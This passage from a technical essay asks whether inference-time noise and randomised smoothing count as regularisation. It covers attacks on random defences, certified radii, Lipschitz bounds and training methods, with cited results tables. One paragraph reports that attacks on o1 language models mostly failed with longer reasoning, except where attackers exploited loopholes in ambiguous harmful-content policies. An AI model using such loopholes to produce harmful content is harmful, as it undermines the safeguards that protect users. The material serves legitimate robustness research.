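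The Jacobian norms are more relevant to adversarial examples. They fell on MNIST but rose on SVHN and CIFAR-10 for both networks, which fits the argument that shifts and flips leave most directions unpenalised. Hernández-García and König cite a study by Novak and colleagues as showing that augmentation consistently makes models less sensitive to perturbations. But LeJeune and colleagues used the Jacobian measure from that study and found no consistent reduction.

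A network's Jacobian norm can grow without the network becoming easier to fool. Doubling every score doubles the norm, but it also doubles the lead of the winning class, so an attacker would have to move the image just as far as before. Still, the increases on SVHN and CIFAR-10 show that, unlike small Gaussian noise, ordinary image augmentation does not reliably act as a Jacobian penalty.

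## The case that noise at inference is not regularisation

Noise added only at inference does not change a network's weights, unlike training noise and data augmentation. This is the main reason to deny that it is regularisation. The argument is strongest when a defence uses one random draw per query, and weaker when it averages over many.

### Noise on a frozen model

Training selects one of the functions that a network can represent. A regulariser changes which function training selects, and its effect remains in the weights after training ends.

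Suppose an operator adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every query to a finished network with weights $w^*$. The loss that produced $w^*$ did not contain $s$, so $w^*$ is the same for every value of $s$. The operator needs no training examples or labels and can protect a network that someone else trained. The operator can also turn the noise off for the next query, whereas nobody can turn off weight decay in a finished network. If the network has memorised quirks of its training set, the noise does not remove them from the weights.

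Some published defences randomise the input at inference. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a defence by Xie and colleagues that rescales a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then randomly pads it with zeros to 331 by 331. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) combines a squeezer with random changes to the input, and presents such randomness as a way to strengthen classifiers that are already trained. In their survey, Opperman and colleagues describe data-based regularisation as manipulating the training dataset or the network's internal representation of the data, and neither defence fits that description easily.

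### One random draw and an average

At inference, as in training, the expected squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of the average output $\bar f(x)$ plus the variance of the output. During training, the variance acts as a penalty because training can reduce it by making the network flatter. At inference the network is frozen, so with one draw per query the variance only adds error. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides the variance by $n$, and the result approaches the deterministic function $\bar f(x)$. For example, if the label is 1, the average output is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.13 with one draw and about 0.041 with a hundred.

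The difference is sharper for class labels. In a problem with two classes, suppose that noisy copies of one image are classified correctly 60% of the time and noisy copies of another 40% of the time. The label from a single draw varies from run to run and is right at those rates, but a vote over a very large number of draws is almost always right on the first image and almost always wrong on the second.

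An attacker can exploit the randomness by trying again. If a classifier is right on an altered image with probability $p$ at each independent attempt, it is right on all $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.9$ and $N = 20$, this is about 12%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tests this on randomised smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the answers into votes. Against an attacker who only resubmitted the same image, voting with fresh noise was less robust than voting with the same stored noise every time, even with 100 copies per vote.

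Randomness can still be useful. Suppose an attacker can fool one classifier only by brightening an image and another only by darkening it. Either classifier alone fails every time, but if the defender picks one at random after the attacker has committed to a change, the answer is right half the time. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves more generally that for any deterministic defence, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. But the benefit comes from hiding a choice from the attacker, not from finding a function that generalises better. If the attacker gets five attempts, the mixture in the example has only a 3% chance of being right every time.

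Picking a classifier at random also provides a guarantee that averaging several classifiers does not. According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), a random pick is never easier to attack than the weakest classifier in the set, because one altered input has to work against whichever classifier is drawn. A classifier that averages the whole set's scores can be easier to attack than every one of its members.

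### The argument from invariance

The frozen-weights argument applies to noise that plays no part in training. But designers often train a network on the transformation they plan to apply at inference, because the network would otherwise misclassify many transformed inputs. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that this training undermines the defence.

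Let $t_\theta$ be a transformation with random settings $\theta$, such as a rotation by a random angle. Gao and colleagues call a classifier $F$ invariant to it if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } x.$$

If this holds, applying the transformation never changes a prediction, so it cannot correct the prediction on an altered input. Training on transformed examples with their original labels pushes the classifier towards this condition. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post by the same researchers, essentially argues that a model that learns to recognise preprocessed inputs is learning to ignore the preprocessing.

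A classifier can be completely invariant to some transformations, such as flips, but it can be completely invariant to Gaussian noise only if it gives every input the same class, because the noise can in principle turn any input into any other. The argument for noise therefore has to be about degrees of invariance.

Gao and colleagues prove such a result for a problem with one input. The two classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, are equally common, and $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1. Without a defence, the best classifier returns the sign of $x$. The defence adds a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker can then move the input by up to $\varepsilon = 1$. The defended classifier returns the sign of $x + \theta - k$, where $k$ is a threshold that training can adjust. Before retraining, $k = 0$, which is too low because the noise raises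 each input by 1 on average. Training on noisy inputs moves the threshold to $k = 1$.

The proof uses derivatives with respect to $k$ to show that, as $k$ moves from 0 to 1, the defended classifier becomes steadily more likely to agree with the undefended one (a probability called the rate of invariance), while the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack falls. A majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise and restores the original classifier, along with its vulnerability.

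Gao and colleagues call the second quantity robust accuracy, but it leaves out the inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The usual definition counts all test inputs, and it gives a different picture. The last three columns below follow from the same model:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Robust accuracy over all inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ |
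| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 50% | 15.9% |
| Noise, old threshold | 71.1% | 70.4% | 60.9% | 50% | 28.9% |
| Noise, retrained threshold | 76.0% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 50% | 24.0% |
| Retrained threshold and vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 50% | 15.9% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the value used in the proof, exactly half of all inputs are both correct and robust at every stage. The share of correct answers that survive the attack is therefore 50% divided by the clean accuracy, and it falls during retraining only because clean accuracy rises. Against the weaker attacker, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, retraining and voting improve robust accuracy. Over all inputs, the theorem's trade-off appears only when the attacker can defeat the original classifier more than half the time.

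Much of the first gain does not need randomness. Adding exactly 1 to every input, with no noise, would raise the share of surviving answers from 59.4% to 67.7%. (The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives this second figure once for the noisy classifier, apparently by mistake.) The shift makes the classifier misclassify many inputs of one class, and the remaining correct answers are harder to overturn on average.

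The final step, in which voting restores the original classifier, also depends on the simple setting. The undefended classifier in that setting has a single threshold, and once retraining has corrected the shift, the noise is symmetric around it, so the vote leaves the threshold in place. But a vote can move the curved decision boundary of a neural network. The theorem clearly illustrates how retraining can undo a defence, but the claim that this happens to real networks rests on the experiments.

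### Experiments on random defences

Gao and colleagues began by asking whether random defences had ever been much of an obstacle. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, moves the input in many small gradient steps. If the model is random, each gradient is noisy, so attackers usually average the gradient over several draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing as a defence, had dismissed an attack over larger choices of randomness as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used expectation over transformation against that defence and reduced its accuracy to zero.

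Averaging was mostly unnecessary. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with random rotations of up to 90 degrees as the defence, an attack using 50 steps with one gradient each succeeded as often as one using 10 steps with five gradients each. Both fooled the model on 100% of the images, or on 99% when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class. Gao and colleagues also repeated published attacks on five defences without the averaging, and still succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time. For random resizing, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. An ordinary attack evidently averages out modest randomness over its many steps.

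Averaging helped the attack when the noise was larger. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on ImageNet, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with averaging and 34.8% without it, using 1,000 gradients in each case.

Gao and colleagues tested invariance by comparing networks before and after fine-tuning on transformed images. One defence they tested was BaRT, which applies several random transformations, such as blurring, swirling and noise, in a random order. They used up to six of its 25 transformations on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. Most of the protection disappeared early, before the network had regained most of its accuracy.

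For Gaussian noise, the appendix gives exact figures on CIFAR-10. The attacker tried to make the network return one particular class and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy, before → after fine-tuning | Attack success, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
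| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

At every noise level, attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning, as the argument predicts. But the networks before fine-tuning are a poor baseline. With ten classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 10%, so the network at the highest noise level was useless. It probably resisted the attack only because its answers hardly depended on the image. Gao and colleagues accept much of this, since they attribute the apparent robustness of such defences to the errors the randomness causes.

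The table also includes no ordinary network, so it does not show that a fine-tuned network with noise is as vulnerable as an ordinary network without noise. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded less often at higher noise levels, though accuracy was also lower. Some of that resistance may come from the weights.

### Why the two uses of noise can conflict

To first order, small Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ changes a score with gradient $g$ by a random amount with variance $s^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$. Training on noisy inputs penalises this variance. A defence that adds noise at inference uses the same variance to hinder the attacker, so successful training reduces the randomness that the defence relies on.

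For example, if the gradient has length 5 and $s = 0.1$, the noise typically moves the score by 0.5. If training cuts the length to 1, the noise moves it by only 0.1, and a small step by the attacker also moves it only a fifth as far. As long as the winning class has kept its lead over the others, the network has become more robust through its weights, as it would with a regulariser, and would remain so with the noise turned off.

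Other transformations may offer no such compensation. A network that learns to ignore flips or small rotations can remain very sensitive to changes in other directions, as the analysis of augmentation showed. Training then stops the transformation from reducing clean accuracy but also makes it useless against attacks, without making the network flatter in the directions an attacker will use. This may partly explain why fine-tuning left BaRT with almost no protection, although BaRT also includes noise and the datasets and networks differed.

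Defences that rely on averaging do not face this conflict. They benefit when noisy copies of an image receive the same class, because that makes the vote harder to overturn. Gao and colleagues exempt randomised smoothing from their criticism when its purpose is to certify a prediction. They also acknowledge that randomness can hinder an attacker who knows little about the defence and can make only a few queries. The conflict arises when a defence trains for invariance but relies on unpredictability, so it is not an objection to every use of noise at inference.

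### Noise as a use of computing power

If noise at inference is not regularisation, it could be classed as test-time augmentation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, puts randomised smoothing in that category, which it treats as a way to use computing power at inference to improve robustness. Its own experiments tested a different way, letting two language models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. Many attacks then succeeded less often, in some cases almost never. The exceptions included requests for harmful content where attackers could look for loopholes in an ambiguous policy.

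This classification reflects a real difference in computation. Weight decay adds no computation to a prediction, whereas a vote over 500 noisy copies needs 500 passes through the network. As with longer reasoning, the operator can decide how much computation to use on each query without changing the weights. Zaremba and colleagues point out that the designer of a smoothing defence must choose the noise with the possible attacks in mind, while longer reasoning needs no such information. They did not test smoothing, so the similarity in method does not show that the two protect in the same way.

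The category of inference-time compute fits averaging over several noise draws much better than it fits a single draw. Adding one noise vector to an image takes almost no computation, and drawing again does not improve the answer unless the defender combines the results. A defence in this category can also be regularisation, because the category describes when the defender does the computation, not how it affects the predictions. For example, test-time image transformations are regularisation in the taxonomy by Kukačka and colleagues and would be inference-time compute in the OpenAI paper.

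### How far the replies succeed

A defender of the wider usage can answer that the broad definition of regularisation sets no condition on the weights, and that the 2017 taxonomy includes test-time methods. This is correct about the word, but the practical part of the frozen-weights argument still holds. Noise at inference will not shrink a network's Jacobian, and its benefit ends when the operator turns it off. Anyone who calls it regularisation in the broad sense still needs a separate theory of how it works.

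A stronger reply is that averaging replaces the original function with a new deterministic one. Suppose a classifier with one input returns class A everywhere except on an interval of width 0.02, where a single mislabelled training example makes it return class B. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, even an input at the centre of the interval gets class B only 8% of the time, so the vote returns class A for every input. The class B interval is still encoded in the weights, but it no longer affects any prediction, which is what a regulariser would have achieved.

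The averaged function does not need fresh randomness either. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing the random values once, storing them, and using the same values in a majority vote for every query. It proves that, with high probability, the resulting deterministic classifier is about as robust as the random one was in expectation, provided the number of stored draws grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

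Experiments by Lucas and colleagues support the same conclusion. Under a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, randomised smoothing had the same robust accuracy with fresh noise as with stored noise when it used about five or more noisy copies. They concluded that the protection comes from combining answers around the input, not from the randomness. Their result for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, is less clear. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one stored noise pattern and 83% when the defence alternated between two. An attacker who knew both patterns could plan for both, so some of the difference may be due to the attack working poorly against changing noise.

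The objection about random answers fails against averaging. The frozen-weights argument still holds, but it matters less because generalisation depends on a model's predictions, and the averaged model's predictions differ from the original's. There are also precedents for regularising after training. Opperman and colleagues count pruning as regularisation, even at the end of training, and Bishop showed how to reach the minimum of his penalised loss by correcting the weights of a network trained without the penalty. However, both methods change the weights, unlike averaging.

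The claim that nobody chooses the averaged function is also only partly true. Once the network and the noise level are fixed, so is the average, and no search takes place. But a designer who tries several noise levels and keeps the one that does best on held-out images is selecting among functions, much as one does when setting the strength of weight decay, although the designer chooses only a single number.

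There is a reply even for a single draw. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, treat a noisy classifier as a fixed rule that assigns each input a set of probabilities over the classes. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, an attacker who moves the input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\alpha$ can raise the probability of an error by at most

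$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2s}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The noisy versions of two nearby inputs overlap, and no classifier can separate them better than the overlap allows. At $\alpha = s = 0.5$ the limit is 38 percentage points. Pinot and colleagues report a clean accuracy above 82% on CIFAR-10 together with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 45% at that distance.

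A single draw of noise constrains the classifier's behaviour as well as confusing attackers, because it provably limits how much an attack can add to the error rate. But this limit is the same for a well-trained network and an untrained one, so it does not make the error rate low to begin with. The individual answers are also still random, so an attacker can keep resubmitting the same image. Single-draw noise therefore has the weakest claim to be regularisation of any kind of inference-time noise.

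## The case that averaging over noise at inference is a Lipschitz constraint

Averaging a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input produces a deterministic function whose slope has an upper limit. This limit depends only on the noise level and holds for any underlying classifier, at every input and in every direction. Randomised smoothing uses it to certify predictions. Calling the average a Lipschitz constraint is therefore correct, but the limit alone does not make a classifier useful or meaningfully robust.

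### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first proof that averaging over noise protects a classifier. They started from differential privacy, a way of adding randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record hardly changes the distribution of results. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their network adds noise to the input or to the features of an early layer, and predicts the class with the highest average score over many draws. If the noise is strong enough for the chosen limit on the attacker, the average score $\bar y_k$ of every class $k$ satisfies

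$$\bar y_k(x) \le e^{a}\, \bar y_k(x') + b$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ within that limit of each other. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are smaller when the noise is stronger. The winning class is safe if its average exceeds $e^{2a}$ times the runner-up's average, plus $(1 + e^{a})\,b$. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and a runner-up at 0.2, the winner needs more than 0.57. Lecuyer and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on the original network's unbounded sensitivity to its input, and pointed out that the averaged output has bounded sensitivity. Their account was thus already close to a Lipschitz constraint.

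Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a larger certified radius for Gaussian noise and gave the method its usual name. A base classifier receives the noisy inputs, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose when the noise is added. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling.

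To certify a prediction, their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most frequent class as the candidate. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for the candidate, and uses that count to compute a 99.9% confidence lower bound on the candidate's true share of the votes. If the bound is above one half, no other class can win, and the procedure returns the candidate with a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains. The fresh copies are necessary because the candidate was chosen for its high count in the first sample, so that count tends to be inflated.

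For example, if the model assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to the candidate class, the lower bound is about 0.897. With noise of standard deviation $s = 0.5$, the certified radius is about 0.63.

A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies, because the procedure only has to check that the most common class's lead over the second most common is too large to be chance. On ImageNet with $s = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images when using 100 copies and on 1% when using 10,000.

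### Why an average cannot be steep

Let $f$ be the base classifier's score for one class, a number between 0 and 1. If the base classifier only casts votes, $f$ is 1 where it chooses the class and 0 elsewhere, so $f$ jumps at the boundary. The averaged score is

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + sZ)\big],$$

where $Z$ is a vector of independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved two lemmas about this function. They stated them for $s = 1$, and the general versions follow from rescaling the input.

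One lemma concerns $\bar f$ itself, whose Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/s$, or about $0.80/s$. The average weights the values of $f$ by a Gaussian density centred on $x$. Moving $x$ moves the density but leaves $f$ where it is, so we can differentiate the density and never need a derivative of $f$. The slope in a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$u \cdot \nabla \bar f(x) = \frac{1}{s}\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + sZ)\,(Z \cdot u)\big].$$

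Since $f$ is at most 1, this cannot exceed $\frac{1}{s}\mathbb{E}\,|Z \cdot u|$, and the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$.

This proof gives a looser bound than necessary. It counts the draws on both sides of $x$ as raising the slope, but if the score is never negative, only draws where $Z \cdot u$ is positive can raise the slope. Keeping only those draws halves the constant to about $0.40/s$.

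The other lemma bounds the Lipschitz constant of $\Phi^{-1}(\bar f(x))$, the probit of the averaged score, by $1/s$. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, so a standard Gaussian variable falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$.

To prove this, we fix the average at some value $p$ and find the $f$ that maximises the slope in direction $u$. The formula for the slope weights each value of $f$ by $Z \cdot u$, so the best choice is $f = 1$ for the fraction $p$ of draws with the largest $Z \cdot u$ and $f = 0$ for the rest. Any other $f$ with the same average could be given a larger slope by moving some of its value from draws with a smaller $Z \cdot u$ to draws with a larger one. The maximum slope is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/s$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. Since the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$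 at $p$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, the chain rule gives $1/s$ as the largest possible slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ applied to the average.

The probit gives a better bound because the bound varies with how one-sided the vote is. With $s = 0.5$, the averaged score can have a slope of up to 0.80 where the score is 0.5, but only 0.35 where it is 0.9 and 0.05 where it is 0.99. With a single Lipschitz constant for $\bar f$, the bound would be 0.80 at every score.

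### The radius

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the true vote shares of the winning class and the runner-up at $x$. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the winner's probit falls by at most $r/s$ and any rival's probit rises by at most $r/s$. No rival can catch up until these changes together cover the gap, so the prediction is safe within

$$R = \frac{s}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

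With $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the probits are 1.28 and $-1.28$. Multiplying their gap of 2.56 by $s/2 = 0.25$ gives a radius of about 0.64. When the runner-up's share is bounded only by $1 - p_A$, as in the sampling procedure, the formula reduces to $R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The bound on $\bar f$ itself gives a much smaller radius for the same votes. Each averaged score can change by up to 1.60 per unit of distance, so the gap of 0.8 between them can shrink by up to 3.19 per unit, and the radius is about 0.25. With the halved constant it would be 0.50. Salman and colleagues remark that their two lemmas give the same radius when the gap is small, but that holds only with the halved constant and vote shares near one half. With the constant they state, the probit lemma gives twice the radius even for such shares. As $p_A$ approaches 1, the difference between the two radii grows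 without bound because the probit of $p_A$ does.

Cohen and colleagues had derived the same radius by finding the base classifier that is easiest to attack among all those that produce the observed vote shares at $x$. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. They also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing changes none of its predictions and the radius equals the distance to the boundary. The Lipschitz argument therefore accounts for the entire certified radius, and none of it depends on confusing the attacker. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the base classifier and the noise level.

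The proofs require only that $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and is measurable, which ensures that the averages exist. The base classifier may be discontinuous, badly trained or itself random. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property, because the certificate depends on the vote share, not on how the model produced it. Training noise limits the slope only on average, near the training points, and while a Taylor series describes the network. Averaging at inference has none of these restrictions, and the noise can be as large as the designer likes.

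The noise level must be the same throughout the region the certificate covers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the level differ between inputs, but its theorem assumes the level is constant in a ball around the input it certifies. If the noise level differed between two neighbouring inputs, their scores would come from different averaged functions, and the lemmas would not relate them.

### Constraints by design and constraints by averaging

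Brau and colleagues set out the same result in their tutorial and conclude that smoothing enforces a Lipschitz constraint "obtained by convolution instead of by construction". Convolution means replacing each value of a function with a weighted average of the values around it. Construction refers to the tutorial's main subject, networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, because it cannot exceed the product of the layers' constants.

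Brau and colleagues describe three ways to build such layers. Cisse and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, $\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert W^{\mathsf T}W - I \rVert_F^2$, which is zero when the weight matrix $W$ preserves all lengths. Because training also minimises the classification loss, the weights come close to meeting this condition but don't meet it exactly. The layers' constants multiply, so if each of ten layers has a constant of 1.1, the bound for the network is about 2.6.

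Parameterisation avoids this problem by having training adjust unconstrained numbers, which a fixed formula turns into permitted weights. One such formula divides a matrix by its largest singular value. For the one-row matrix $(3, 4)$, that value is 5, so the result is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Manifold optimisation instead maintains the constraint through the update rule. The weights start as an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and every step produces another orthogonal matrix. For a rotation in two dimensions, training would change only the angle.

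| Method | Where the constraint enters | Does the limit hold exactly? | Cost of a certified prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | Training loss | Only approximately | One pass, once the constant is known |
| Parameterisation | Formula for the weights | Yes | One pass |
| Manifold optimisation | Update rule | Yes | One pass |
| Randomised smoothing | Average over noisy inputs | Yes, for the true average | Many passes |

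*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) treats smoothing and Lipschitz networks as separate families, and reports that both currently lead in certifying against changes of limited Euclidean length. Separating them makes sense because Lipschitz methods affect which function training selects, either through a penalty or by restricting the set of functions available. An operator can add smoothing to a finished network whose weights are frozen, when it is too late to affect that selection.

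The objection holds for a network whose designer never planned to smooth it, but the difference is only in when the designer imposes the constraint. Like parameterisation, smoothing uses a fixed operation to turn any weights $w$ into a function $\bar f_w$ within the Lipschitz limit. If training takes that operation into account, it selects from a constrained set, as it does in a parameterised network.

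Ordinary training on noisy copies already does this indirectly. Let $q$ be the probability that the base classifier gives to the correct class on one noisy copy. By the convexity of the negative logarithm,

$$-\log \mathbb{E}[q] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log q].$$

The right-hand side is the usual training loss with noise, and the left-hand side is the loss of the averaged probability. If two noisy copies of an input give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average of the two losses is 1.20, while the average probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Lowering the noisy loss in training therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged function, even though training never computes that function.

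Smoothing also fits one definition of explicit regularisation well. Hernández-García's thesis reserved that term for techniques that shrink the set of functions a model can compute, and averaging over noise removes every score function that is too steep.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* that averaging over Gaussian noise also limits a function's curvature. Smoothing therefore cannot approximate every function that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, although some networks built from Lipschitz layers can. The curvature limit can enlarge a certificate. Suppose a class has 60% of the votes in a two-class problem, and the averaged score is flat at that point. The votes for the other class cannot then all come from one side. The worst case puts 20% on each side, which raises the certified radius from $0.25s$ to about $0.68s$.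 However, Levine and colleagues found only marginal gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, partly because estimating the slope takes many samples.

### Why the limit needs a margin

A classifier that gives every image the same class satisfies any Lipschitz limit and has an infinite certified radius, so the hard part is limiting the slope while still separating the classes. Scaling down all the scores does not help, because it shrinks the margins along with the Lipschitz constant. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, write that achieving a large certified radius can be viewed as learning a classifier with a small Lipschitz constant, but this is true only for a given margin.

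A large margin is equally uninformative without a limit on the slope. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the correct class led by 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

For a smoothed classifier, the margin is the one-sidedness of the vote. At $s = 0.5$, a radius of 0.5 requires 84.1% of the votes, a radius of 1 requires 97.7% and a radius of 1.5 requires 99.87%. Doubling the noise lowers the share needed for a radius of 1 to 84.1%, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, so the base classifier may not reach even that. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

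| Radius | Noise level $s$ | Share of votes needed | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97.7% | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 97.7% | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 99.87% | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

A rough calculation connects the vote to the slope of the base network. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by $m$ at $x$, and the lead changes almost linearly with gradient $g$ over the range of the noise. The lead on a noisy copy is then Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s \lVert g \rVert$, so the correct class wins a share $\Phi\big(m/(s\lVert g \rVert)\big)$ of the votes. Putting this into the formula for the radius gives

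$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = \frac{m}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

The noise level cancels, so the radius is the lead divided by the length of the gradient. With a lead of 1, shortening the gradient from 5 to 1 raises the radius from 0.2 to 1. Smoothing has certified the robustness that the base network already had, as expected from the result for linear classifiers. Any increase must come from a larger lead or a smaller gradient, and training noise induces a penalty that encourages a smaller gradient. Over distances at which the base network is far from linear, this formula no longer applies, and smoothing can also change the predictions.

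### Training for one-sided votes

Lecuyer and colleagues trained their networks with the noise layer in place, and Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with the same level of Gaussian noise they planned to use at inference. In high dimensions, noisy images look almost nothing like clean ones, so a base classifier trained only on clean images is unlikely to classify noisy ones correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) concludes that smoothing applies to any model in theory but in practice needs one that is robust to noise.

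Salman and colleagues ran adversarial training on the smoothed classifier. At each step, they drew one to eight noise vectors and searched for the change to the image that most reduced the correct class's average probability over those draws. They then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the altered image. The attack has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If it averaged the losses instead, it would search for an image that remains adversarial for the base classifier under noise, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier produced smaller certified radii, since it prepares the network for attacks on unaveraged predictions.

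Other methods add a term to the loss. Zhong and Tandon describe MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, as regularisation that maximises an approximate certified radius. The consistency penalty of Jeong and Shin grows when the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image differ from their average. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain the common aim of these methods as a base classifier whose output varies little under noise. The results that the original papers reported on CIFAR-10 are:

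| How the base classifier was trained | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise only | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| MACER | 59% | 46% | 38% |
| Consistency penalty | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |

The same Lipschitz limit applies in every row for a given noise level, yet certified accuracy at radius 1 rises from 22% to about 38%. The additional training evidently produced margins that noise alone did not. The comparison slightly favours Salman and colleagues, who chose the best model for each radius from a large grid of settings, but that selection cannot explain gains of about 15 points on 10,000 test images. Their improvement on ImageNet, from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, is less certain because it was measured on 500 images. The abstention rate also fell, from 29.5% to 5.8%, among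 the models that did best on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.

These results suggest that MACER and the consistency penalty make the votes more one-sided, and that averaging at inference turns those votes into a guarantee. The two training methods are regularisation in the narrow sense, because they add terms to the training loss.

Horváth and colleagues obtained larger margins without a new training objective, by using several networks as the base classifier. They averaged the scores of $k$ networks that differed only in their random seeds. If the effects of noise on two networks have correlation $\zeta$, averaging multiplies the variance of the lead due to noise by

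$$\frac{1 + \zeta(k - 1)}{k}.$$

With $\zeta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, this is 0.55. In their model, where the lead is Gaussian, an 84% share of the votes would become about 91% if noise were the only source of variance. Drawing more noisy copies for a single network only makes the estimate of its share more precise, without raising the share itself. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks increased the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over their best member.

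Zhong and Tandon combined a constraint in training with averaging over noise at inference. Their method penalises the local Lipschitz constant of the network's first few layers and adds the noise after them. If the noise certifies a radius of 0.5 in feature space, and any change to the input changes the features by at most half as much, the certified radius at the input is 1, provided that this limit holds out to a distance of 1 from the input. The method reached 43.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1. Both constraints enter the same bound, which is good evidence that they are mathematically of the same type.

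### What the guarantee costs

Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. An uncertified prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. A network with Lipschitz layers needs one pass for both the prediction and the certificate.

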